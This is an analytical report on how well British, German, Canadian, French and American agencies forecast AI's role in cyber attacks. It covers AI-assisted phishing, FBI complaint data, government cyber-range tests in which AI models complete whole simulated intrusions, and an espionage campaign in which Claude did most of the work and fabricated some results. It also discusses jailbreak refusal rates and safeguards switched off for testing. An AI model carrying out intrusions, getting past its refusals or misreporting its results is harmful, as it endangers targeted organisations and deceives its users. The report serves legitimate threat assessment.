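AISI's tasks cover only some of the skills an intruder needs, and few human experts have been timed on the longest tasks. But the estimate of 4.7 months does not depend much on any single model. Leaving one out gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

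### The same 30% with a rising rate

If the monthly chance of a fully automated attack instead doubles every 8 months, and the total over 32 months is still 30%, most of the risk falls near the end. The chance by early December 2026 is then about 9%, or about 5% if the monthly chance doubles every 4.7 months.

Quiet months are also much weaker evidence in this case. If nothing had happened by December 2026, the chance of an event in the remaining 13 months would still be 23% with the slower doubling and 26% with the faster one, compared with 13% at an even rate. A quiet first year and a half would therefore not show that the analysts had been too gloomy.

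The assumption that risk doubles in step with task length is only an illustration, since attackers also need a motive and access to a capable model. If AI improves faster than the analysts expected, the total should rise. The NCSC published its 30% forecast nine months before AISI published the 4.7-month estimate, so someone using the forecast in late 2026 would have reason to raise it even without a confirmed attack.

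### "No significant breakthrough"

The January 2024 assessment assumes "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period it covers. NCSC analysts added that such a breakthrough could significantly affect malware and the exploitation of zero-days, and that the assumption should be kept under review.

This can be read as an honest statement of the forecast's conditions, since the analysts told readers where it stopped applying and which parts were most likely to be wrong if its assumptions failed. Their judgments on phishing relied on tools that already existed.

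The assumption of no "significant breakthrough" towards transformative AI could also be used to excuse a failed forecast. The glossary defines transformative AI as an advanced system with a "transformative impact on society" and gives artificial general intelligence, AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, as one example. It gives no test for what counts as a "significant breakthrough" towards such a system. The reasoning models of late 2024 arrived within the two-year forecast period and sped up progress on hacking tasks. An analyst defending the forecast could call them a breakthrough if it failed and ordinary progress if it succeeded.

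The analysts also gave no probability for the assumption itself, and that can matter. Say they put advanced uses of AI at 30% without a breakthrough. If a breakthrough had a 10% chance and would have raised the figure to 90%, the overall probability would be

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90% = 36%

That is just above the top of the British range for "unlikely". With a 20% chance of a breakthrough, the figure would be 42%, which counts as a "realistic possibility". The assumption was reasonable, but a reader planning for all outcomes needed to know how likely it was to hold.

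### Lagging defences and "technical surprise"

The May 2025 assessment has no such general assumption, but the NCSC did assume "a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations" for one judgment, the "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable by 2027.

This condition is reasonable because the NCSC publishes assessments partly so that organisations will improve their defences, and a forecast that ignored this could fail because people had acted on it. But the NCSC didn't define a lag or explain how anyone would measure vulnerability. If critical systems turned out to be no more vulnerable, the agency could say that defences had kept up. If a "lag" means that defences improve more slowly than attacks, greater vulnerability follows almost by definition, which makes a probability of 40 to 50% look oddly low.

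Elsewhere in the assessment, the analysts saw only a "remote chance" of universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and considered it almost certain that a large proportion of systems would be more vulnerable than those keeping pace. The condition seems fair as advice to the people who run critical systems, but it makes the forecast nearly impossible to score, because the analysts didn't say how many of the more vulnerable systems would be critical.

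"Technical surprise is likely" is a broader qualification. On the British scale, "likely" means a 55 to 75% chance, so the phrase means that something unexpected will probably happen. The analysts may have been admitting how little anyone could know about a fast-moving technology, which is useful to a company deciding whether to keep money in reserve. The statement could also be read as a ready excuse for any mistake, because it specifies neither the kind of surprise nor its direction, and even a stall in AI progress would have counted.

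The warning is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the text, which uses "almost certain" or "almost certainly" nearly twenty times, counting repeats. Many of those judgments are only about the direction of change, and a surprise would probably not reverse them. A surprise was most likely to overturn the forecasts that set a limit on what AI could do, including the judgment that fully automated attacks were "unlikely". The analysts could have attached the warning to that judgment and explained what would change their minds.

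### A two-year cycle in a faster field

If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 8 months, it grows eightfold in the two years between Canada's national assessments. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold, enough to go from 16-minute tasks to nine-hour ones. In the year between American assessments, it would grow about three- to sixfold. Task length is a crude measure of danger, but by the time the next assessment is published, attackers may have stopped using the tools described in the last one.

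New abilities also reach ordinary criminals sooner than they used to. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If only closed models have an ability when an agency publishes a two-year assessment, that ability could therefore be freely available well before the next edition.

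The NCSC replaced its first AI assessment after 15 months and its second after 18, each before the period it covered had ended. Replacing forecasts early keeps readers up to date, but it also draws attention away from the older ones before anyone can check them. The period for the forecasts to 2027 has not ended yet.

Agencies also issue notices between assessments. Canada's Cyber Centre did so in June, October and November 2026. In Britain, the Annual Review covered events up to 31 August, so it doesn't include the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC had seen since September. Martin reported that the agency attributed this largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI. In December, within weeks of publishing its assessment to 2028, the NCSC announced "a major step change" in what AI can do for attackers. The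 NCSC may have expected such a change when it wrote the assessment, so the announcement doesn't show that the assessment was wrong.

Agencies can issue notices like these quickly, but the notices seldom replace a dated forecast with a new one. An agency could keep its two-year cycle and say in advance what evidence would make it revise a judgment early, such as a doubling time below six months or the first confirmed attack without human direction. In 2024 the NCSC asked for its assumption about breakthroughs to be kept under review, but it didn't say what would count as a breakthrough.

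## Did AI help phishing and reconnaissance first, as the agencies agreed it would?

The agencies agree more about social engineering than about any other part of an attack. From January 2024, British, German, Canadian and French analysts all named it as one of the main things attackers use AI for, and most of them added some form of research on targets. Attackers did take up AI early for both. It is harder to show that AI made attackers more successful, because official statistics record how many people report a crime but not how many messages criminals send.

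### What each agency wrote

The NCSC wrote in January 2024 that AI would "primarily" help attackers with social engineering. It also judged that AI "almost certainly" made social engineering and reconnaissance more effective, more efficient and harder to detect.

Germany's BSI followed three months later with *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?* (2024). According to the announcement, which the industry network Silicon Saxony republished as *BSI* (2024), the agency was already seeing misuse in two areas in particular, social engineering and malicious code. The announcement didn't mention reconnaissance. A German news report, heise online's *BSI*, quotes the agency's warning of an "unprecedented quality" in phishing attempts.

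In October 2024 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security judged that criminals and states were "almost certainly" using language models to improve social engineering. It was a little less sure about reconnaissance, judging that foreign intelligence services were "very likely" using AI to search bulk data for people and systems of interest and to plan further operations from what they found.

The French agency ANSSI published last, in February 2026. Its *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* lists social engineering and reconnaissance together as the first of three ways attackers use generative AI, ahead of writing malicious code and sorting stolen data.

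American officials instead stressed the use of AI in data extortion, in which criminals steal records and demand money to keep them private. ExecutiveGov reported that Tulsi Gabbard noted this use when she testified as Director of National Intelligence in March 2026. The victims included foreign governments, health care and emergency services.

| Agency | Date | What attackers use AI for | Probability word |
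|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC (UK) | Jan 2024 | Better reconnaissance and social engineering | Almost certainly (95% or more) |
| BSI (Germany) | Apr 2024 | Social engineering and malicious code | None |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Oct 2024 | Social engineering | Almost certainly (90 to 99%) |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Oct 2024 | Analysis of bulk data by foreign intelligence services | Very likely (75 to 89%) |
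| ANSSI (France) | Feb 2026 | Social engineering and reconnaissance, malicious code, sorting stolen data | None |
| ODNI (US), as reported by ExecutiveGov | Mar 2026 | Data extortion | None |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Jun 2026 | Phishing, voice scams and deepfakes; finding and combining software weaknesses | None |

The agencies disagree mostly about malicious code. The BSI listed it with phishing as something attackers were already using AI for, while NCSC analysts expected AI to help only a little with it in the near term. In June 2026 the Canadians described the AI threat starting with software vulnerabilities, but phishing still came first on their list of what attackers were already using AI for.

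These agencies did not reach their views independently. ANSSI cites the NCSC's first two AI assessments, and Britain and Canada share intelligence through the Five Eyes. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, assumed, as the British had three months earlier, that there would be no significant breakthrough in AI in the near future. The four agencies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had started from its own cases.

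### The British uplift table

The NCSC's January 2024 assessment contains the most detailed version of the consensus, a table in which analysts rated how much AI would help three classes of attacker at five stages of an attack over the next two years.

The top class is highly capable states, which are well funded and skilled in both AI and hacking. The middle class includes other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised criminals. The novices are less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause.

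| Class of attacker | Reconnaissance | Social engineering, including phishing and passwords | Malware and other tools | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Uplift |
| Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Moderate | Uplift | Minimal | Minimal | Uplift |
| Novices | Uplift | Significant, from a low base | Moderate, from a low base | No uplift | Uplift |

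On this scale, "uplift" with no qualifier ranks above "moderate". Only one of the fifteen entries is "significant", the one for novices' phishing. A novice who writes poor English and has never studied a target has the most to gain from a tool that writes well and researches targets. The analysts expected this uplift to help novices break into more devices and accounts.

The smallest gains are in lateral movement, which means spreading through a network after getting in. The analysts thought this would still depend on human expertise, so AI would help only people who already had some, and novices would get "no uplift".

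In the exfiltration column, the NCSC gives all three classes of attacker "uplift", which for the two stronger classes is a higher rating than they get for reconnaissance. Its reason is that AI can summarise data quickly, which lets a thief find the valuable files among thousands of others. By these ratings, "phishing and stolen data first" would describe the forecast for skilled attackers better than "phishing and reconnaissance first".

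The text around the table doesn't always match it. One paragraph gives most of the middle class of attackers only "moderate" uplift in social engineering and exfiltration over eighteen months, but the table gives them the higher rating over two years. The analysts may have expected the gains to grow in the last six months, or they may have used "moderate" in its everyday sense. Another paragraph limits any gains in malware and exploits to attackers who are already capable, but the table shows a bigger gain there for novices than for organised criminals.

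The ratings also have no units. "Significant uplift" could mean that novices fool twice as many people or ten times as many, and the analysts didn't say how to measure it. At most, later evidence could show that they ranked the stages or the attackers in the wrong order.

### How AI makes deception cheaper

The simplest way language models help phishers is by removing the bad spelling and odd phrasing that used to give many phishing emails away, especially when the sender was writing in a foreign language. According to Silicon Saxony, the BSI concluded in 2024 that checking for such mistakes was no longer enough to spot a fraudulent message.

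Personalising a phishing message used to take time, because someone had to read the target's public profiles, work out who the target's boss was and write a message that fitted. A model can summarise the profiles and draft the message in seconds, then do the same for the next target. It can also imitate a particular person's writing style. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security described the result as personalised phishing "at scale".

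Stolen data makes phishing messages even more convincing. A gang that has copied a company's emails can learn which invoices are due and how the staff address each other, if it can find those details among everything else. The NCSC expected each theft to supply data for faster and more precise later attacks.

Cloned voices and faces extend the same deception to phone and video calls, where people are used to trusting what they hear and see.

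AI can help an attacker without making the messages any more convincing. The number of victims is the number of messages multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose a gang can research and write 20 tailored emails a day, and one in 20 works. It gets one victim a day. If AI lets the gang send 400 emails a day but only one in 40 works, it gets ten victims a day, even though the success rate has halved. Both greater scale and greater success count as AI uplift, but they call for different defences. Better filters help against large numbers of messages, while more convincing messages call for checks that don't depend on a clerk's judgment, such as phoning a supplier on a known number before paying.

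### What victims told the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first edition to count complaints that mention AI. The center received 22,364 such complaints in 2025, or 2.2% of the total, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | Complaints in 2025 | Complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
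| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Malware | 893 | 42 | 4.7% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |

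Phishing, the crime the agencies expected AI to help most, comes last. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, is only slightly ahead. Taken at face value, these figures would show that the agencies' consensus was wrong.

But they mostly measure what victims notice. Someone who loses money after watching a famous investor in a strange video may well suspect AI, while someone who clicks on a well-written phishing email has no reason to. The FBI likewise took its investment figures as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Errors in the other direction are also possible, since some victims will blame AI for an ordinary scam.

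The average loss in complaints that mention AI was about $40,000, nearly double the $20,700 for all complaints. This gap is weak evidence that AI makes fraud more damaging, because most of it comes from investment fraud, which involves very large sums and makes up a much bigger share of the AI complaints. Without investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 for complaints that mention AI and $13,100 for all complaints.

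### More phishing or better phishing?

In 2024 the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers have managed to harness AI. This test is flawed because all three can increase for other reasons.

Volume has certainly increased. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the FBI received 859,532 complaints of all kinds in 2024, so the 2025 total was 17% higher. For people over 60, the FBI also published three years of figures by type of crime:

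| Complaints from people over 60 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 2,856 | 23,252 | 48,064 |
| Business email compromise | 3,080 | 3,300 | 4,566 |
| Government impersonation | 3,517 | 4,521 | 8,628 |
| Technical support fraud | 17,696 | 16,777 | 21,334 |

Phishing complaints rose eightfold in 2024 and then doubled. The eightfold rise seems too abrupt to attribute to AI, which criminals already had in 2023. A change in how people report phishing, a change in how the FBI classifies it, or one very large campaign could produce a jump like that.

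Business email compromise is probably a better test, because it depends heavily on a believable message. Complaints about it hardly changed in 2024 and rose 38% in 2025. The average loss per complaint was about $124,000 in both 2023 and 2025. This is consistent with criminals reaching more people without taking more from each, though the figures cover only one age group and only victims who filed complaints.

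Canadian losses don't show an obvious effect either. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security put reported fraud losses at C$383 million in 2021, C$530 million in 2022 and C$567 million in 2023. Losses grew by 38% in the year before chatbots became widely available and by 7% in the year after. The centre also linked the spread of phishing to ready-made kits that criminals sell each other, with templates and instructions. These kits help novices in much the same way as AI does, so the two effects are hard to separate.

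Cofense, which sells protection against phishing, counted a malicious email every 19 seconds, according to The European's *AI-driven phishing surges 204% as firms face a malicious email*. Nearly one in five had no link or attachment and imitated a routine exchange between colleagues. Among malicious attachments, 82% had a unique digital fingerprint despite delivering identical contents, which defeats filters that look for repeats. Cofense also found that AI had removed many of the language errors that used to signal fraud.

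This is good evidence that the messages were polished and varied, though it calls for some caution because the company profits from alarm. It doesn't show how many recipients fell for them. The FBI's figures include victims but not the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from those either.

NCSC analysts judged in 2024 that AI almost certainly made social engineering more effective, but they cited no controlled experiment that measured this. In such an experiment, researchers send AI-written messages to one randomly chosen group and human-written messages to another, then compare how many people in each group click. The analysts also had classified intelligence, so they may have had evidence they couldn't publish, but readers had to take the claim about effectiveness on trust. The claim about efficiency needs less proof, since anyone can see how quickly a chatbot writes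 an email.

### Phishing's share of break-ins

If AI had made phishing much more effective relative to other methods, more intrusions should now begin with it. A figure in the NCSC's Annual Review comes close to testing this. It shows that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts (reported in Constantin, 2026, *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028*).

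The combined figure doesn't show whether phishing's share changed. If phishing had doubled from 20% of incidents to 40% while attacks on applications fell by 20 percentage points, the total would still be 88%. The categories may also overlap. If an attacker phishes a clerk's password and logs in with it a month later, the break-in involves both phishing and misuse of a valid account.

Constantin also reports that most successful attacks still used familiar methods, namely known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials and social engineering. This supports the NCSC's 2024 judgment that the threat up to 2025 would come from the "evolution and enhancement" of existing techniques, though the same finding would also be true if AI had made no difference.

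### Cloned voices and invented applicants

Victims are more likely to notice deepfakes than any other form of AI deception, yet recorded losses are small. The FBI counted just over $5 million in losses in 2025 from distress scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. That is about 0.02% of all losses reported to it.

Companies lost $30 million to business email compromise in cases that mentioned AI, about 1% of all losses from that crime. The average loss per complaint was $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise in general. Only 135 of the complaints mentioned AI, so a few very large thefts could account for the difference.

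Reported losses from employment fraud involving AI were under $13 million, but fake job applicants matter more for intrusions than that figure suggests. The FBI thought they were generally trying to get into private computer networks, and an impostor who is hired gets a working account from the employer without having to phish anyone. The FBI described online interviews in which the applicant's lips didn't quite match the voice, or a cough could be heard but not seen.

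ANSSI described a related case in which the North Korean group Lazarus reportedly used generative AI between 2024 and 2025 to create social media profiles for fake companies and employees. It also noted that many criminals use deepfake services that cost a few tens of dollars. These low prices support the prediction that AI would lower the barrier for novices, at least for impersonation.

### Research on targets

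Most of the evidence on reconnaissance comes from the companies whose AI the attackers used. ANSSI cited Google's count of state-linked groups that used its Gemini model in 2023 and 2024: at least 20 linked to China, ten to Iran, nine to North Korea and three to Russia. Iranian groups reportedly used Gemini to research experts and organisations that interested them.

In a later report on the last months of 2025, Google described language models as "essential tools" for state hackers' technical research, choice of targets and phishing lures. It had not yet seen such groups gain abilities that would fundamentally change the threat. Both findings fit the British table, in which skilled attackers get moderate help with reconnaissance. But a count of groups doesn't measure how much AI helped them, because a group that asked Gemini three questions counts the same as one that planned a whole campaign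 with it. Nobody has published how many hours of research Gemini saved or whether the targets were better chosen.

Some evidence supports the exfiltration ratings too. In February 2025, thirteen months after the NCSC published its table, Ukraine's cyber defence department said that Russian operators had used generative AI to sift large amounts of stolen data for useful information, according to ANSSI. This is the use the British analysts had in mind. Again, the report shows that attackers used AI this way, but it doesn't show how much the AI helped.

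ANSSI's own observations are more modest. It wrote that it knew of no AI-assisted attack on a French target, but that during its investigations it had repeatedly found websites that appeared to be AI-generated. Attackers used these sites to host malware or to collect technical details about visitors before choosing whom to attack. Both statements can be true if the websites were aimed at people elsewhere, or if the agency was unwilling to call an attack AI-assisted just because a website looked machine-made, which is difficult to prove.

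### Forecast or description?

Much of the consensus was about things that had already happened. In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that attackers of every type and skill level were "already using AI", and that ransomware criminals were among those using it for reconnaissance, phishing and coding. It predicted that this would continue and grow. The BSI also described what it was "currently" seeing, and the Canadian judgment was in the present tense.

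Some of the evidence was public by then. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reproduced a worldwide count of generative AI incidents, not only cyber attacks, that caused or nearly caused harm. The count rose from 36 in 2022 to 107 in 2023 and was projected to reach 138 in 2024, so the steepest rise came before any of the agencies in the table had published.

The NCSC also thought it "almost certain" that capable criminal groups would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay. ANSSI noted that reports from 2023 already described chatbots without safety restrictions for sale on criminal forums at about $100 a month. The NCSC may have meant better products than these, but it didn't say how good a product would have to be to count.

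The agencies' description was accurate and still useful. A company that read the British assessment in early 2024 had good reason to stop relying on staff to spot phishing emails by their bad grammar. But the agencies deserve little credit for foresight, since they ran almost no risk of being wrong.

The British table's bolder claims ranked one group or stage above another. One was that novices would gain most from AI in phishing, which could be proved wrong but is still largely untested. Complaints to the FBI seldom show how skilled the criminal was, and Google's count covers mainly state-linked groups, the ones its analysts can identify. To test the claim, investigators would need to have recorded each attacker's apparent skill alongside the method of entry since before 2023.

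## Can AI carry out an intrusion by itself, and what did each agency say?

In an end-to-end autonomous attack, AI carries out every step, from research on the target to the theft or damage, without a person directing it. AI that writes a phishing email helps with only one stage. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that advanced end-to-end autonomous attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would need to stay "in the loop". By December 2026 two AI models had broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed attempt. These results do not settle whether the forecast was right, because the NCSC may not have meant it to cover simulated networks.

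### Ability, use and the absence of a person

People often confuse three claims about AI and intrusions: that a model can carry out an entire intrusion in a test, that attackers use AI for most of the steps, and that an advanced attack has run with no person involved.

If a government laboratory runs a model on a simulated copy of a food distributor's network and the model reaches the backups, the laboratory has shown that the model can do this in a simulation. If a gang seeking a ransom from the distributor has AI write the emails, search the network and sort the stolen records while one member approves each step, attackers are using AI for most of the steps. An attack has run without a person only if the gang enters the company's name and AI then breaks in and copies the records with no further human involvement.

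Attackers can hand over most of an intrusion to AI before any model can finish one alone, because a person can cover the steps that the model gets wrong. This seems to be what happened. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a campaign run mostly by AI, five months before any model completed the simplest of the British government's simulated company networks.

An agentic attack framework is software that lets an AI model plan and run hacking tools. The operator gives the model a goal, and the model chooses a tool. The software runs the tool and returns the output, which the model uses to choose what to run next. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or runs out of time or money. The software works in much the same way in a test and in an attack.

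Hacking suits this loop unusually well. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that attackers have a clear measure of success, since an intrusion tool either works or doesn't. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he thought defence was harder to automate because it often has no such measure, and because a mistaken fix can take down the system it was meant to protect. A failed attack does much less harm to the attacker than a mistaken fix does to the defender, which makes it easier to leave an attacking machine unsupervised.

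### The judgments in date order

| Date | Agency | What it wrote | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | BSI (Germany) | No AI could yet compromise any network it chose by itself, and none was likely to soon | Ability |
| May 2025 | NCSC (UK) | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027"; skilled people will need to stay in the loop | Attacks with no person, and ability |
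| Feb 2026 | ANSSI (France) | No AI system had yet shown that it could carry out every stage of an attack alone | Ability |
| Mar 2026 | ODNI (US), as reported by ExecutiveGov | Attackers had used AI in data extortion | Use |
| Jun 2026 | Five Eyes agencies | AI "lowers barriers" and makes attacks faster and more complex | Use |
| Oct 2026 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Agentic AI links stages of an attack and carries them out with less human direction | Use |
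| Nov 2026 | NCSC (UK), as reported by Constantin | China, Russia and other states "highly likely" to use AI routinely by 2028 | Use |
| Dec 2026 | NCSC (UK), as reported by KBY Technologies | "Possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks | Ability |

Most of the disagreement in the table goes away once the claims are separated. German, British and French officials doubted that AI could attack alone, and their allies appeared to contradict them a few months later. But the BSI and ANSSI were describing what AI could do when they wrote, and both descriptions fit the test results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks two years earlier. The BSI published its paper in April 2024. ANSSI made its statement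 about two months before a model first finished AISI's simulated company network, and that later result doesn't make the statement wrong.

The American, Canadian and Five Eyes statements are about how attackers use AI. When Gabbard (2026) presented the American assessment to the Senate intelligence committee on 18 March, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, the known example was data extortion, a crime in which a person still picks the victim and makes the demand. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* quotes the Five Eyes leaders on lower barriers and less time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. Australia and New Zealand both signed that statement, which is consistent with thinking fully automated attacks unlikely.

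NCSC New Zealand said frontier models were skilled at "autonomous task execution", but it was describing the models in general. Its warning about attackers was about how fast and at what scale they could exploit newly found flaws.

The NCSC's estimate of what AI can do clearly rose over 19 months. In May 2025 it wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". On 1 December 2026, as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. That phrase doesn't fit the agency's own yardstick, which has no number for "possible".

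The forecasts reported from the NCSC's annual review in November leave open whether people will stay involved, because a state could use AI "routinely" with an officer approving every step. According to the NCSC's summary, AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors", which suggests that its analysts were still thinking of human attackers.

### The first complete run on a simulated network

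AISI tests AI on whole intrusions using cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The Last Ones, one of its earlier ranges, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish all 32 steps of the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

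A small calculation helps to show why finishing is so much harder than getting most of the way. If every step had the same chance of success, and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to finish in 30% of its attempts:

0.963³² ≈ 0.30

A model with a 90% chance of completing each step would finish the whole attack about 3% of the time, so a model can be reliable at most steps and still be far from working alone. This calculation is simplified, because the real steps varied in difficulty and a model can retry after a mistake. If the steps had been equally hard, the average attempt would have ended after about 18 steps. AISI recorded an average of 22, so the failures probably came disproportionately late in the attack.

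The test conditions favoured Mythos Preview because it started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and actions that would have set off security alerts carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

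Mythos Preview initially failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. AISI reported in May that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six between the two Mythos versions could be partly luck, since a model with a true success rate of 45% could easily produce either result. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version had improved.

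### Zero Energy

AISI designed its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in the earlier ranges, but did not plant one in Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed its design.

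| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| First reported success | April 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Results | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, later version 6 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Planted way in | Yes | No |
| Security controls | Weak | Stronger, including automated controls |
| People defending it | None | None |
| Starting point | Access to the network | More internal access than AISI intended, but no login credentials |

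A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, though AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. It might not always succeed, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a one in twenty chance of that result.

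The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Most headlines were about the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50.

The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI described this as "original and experimental security research". This matters for the forecast because originality is part of what people usually mean by an "advanced" attack.

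OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical", the top level on its own cyber security scale. One criterion is whether a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. AISI, a British government body, said its results supported the rating. It thereby endorsed a description of AI's abilities close to what another British government body had called unlikely in May 2025, although a model can meet OpenAI's criterion in a laboratory.

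### What a win on Zero Energy leaves open

The test's largest gap was that no security team was watching the network or responding, although automated controls were running. It therefore couldn't show whether either model would avoid detection or keep its access. The median run took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert team plenty of time to respond but would be little help to a company with nobody on duty at night. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thought attacks by these models would probably be detectable, and it cautioned against concluding from the results that AI could already reliably break into well-protected organisations.

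A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had planned, and AISI treated the runs as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models can break in from outside. This limitation is less serious because attackers can often get a foothold with a stolen password or a phishing email, and AI already helps with phishing. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold separately.

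Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that a small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but takes less work to explore. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

GPT-6 Astra did less well in evaluations by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, than on AISI's hardest network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on scenarios that require a full attack, from planning to recovery after mistakes. On a separate set of challenges using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of those labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. Because the model failed at many of these tasks, its wins in every completed run on AISI's network shouldn't be taken as a success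 rate against companies in general.

AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies when it sells the models. With them on, an attacker faces refusals. OpenAI's *path to astra* gives Astra a refusal rate of 91.5% on tests in which people try to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten tries would give a 59% chance of at least one success. But real tries aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. An intrusion also needs many answers, so one success would seldom be enough.

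Safeguards matter less once open models, which attackers can run on their own computers, have similar abilities. The NCSC expected this to happen during 2027, based on AISI's finding that open models trail the best models by four to six months. Starting from AISI's tests in mid-November 2026, that lag would end between mid-March and mid-May 2027, before the latest end date for the May 2025 forecast.

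### The espionage campaign of 2025

The first prominent case of attackers handing most of an intrusion to AI became public in November 2025. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described an operation it detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

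Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in a campaign, for instance to approve the move from research to intrusion or to decide which data to take. Claude sometimes made up results, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its output. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

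Critics doubted how much the episode showed. Anthropic published no technical traces that other investigators could use to look for the same attackers, so outsiders could not check its account. Security researchers quoted by the technology news site Ars Technica questioned whether attackers were getting so much more out of these models than everyone else could. The attackers had mostly used well-known hacking tools and broke into only a few of the thirty targets.

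The percentage is also hard to interpret because it depends on what one counts. If a model issues 5,000 commands and a person makes five decisions, the model has done 99.9% of the actions, but the five decisions could still have determined whether the operation succeeded. Counting hours of labour saved, or steps that needed a person's judgment, would give different figures.

Even if Anthropic's estimate is right, the campaign fits the NCSC's forecast of four months earlier rather well. The NCSC had written that skilled attackers would "almost certainly" go on experimenting with automating parts of an attack, and had called the result "human-machine teaming". It had also judged it "highly likely" that they would use AI-enabled automation for evasion and scale by 2027. An operation against thirty targets, with people approving the main decisions, is good evidence for the part about scale. The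 campaign is also consistent with ANSSI's statement of February 2026, because 80 or 90% of the stages is less than all of them.

### Attack frameworks and the autumn of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. Criminals had begun using agentic frameworks that security testers had developed for red teaming, which means attacking an organisation with its permission to find its weaknesses.

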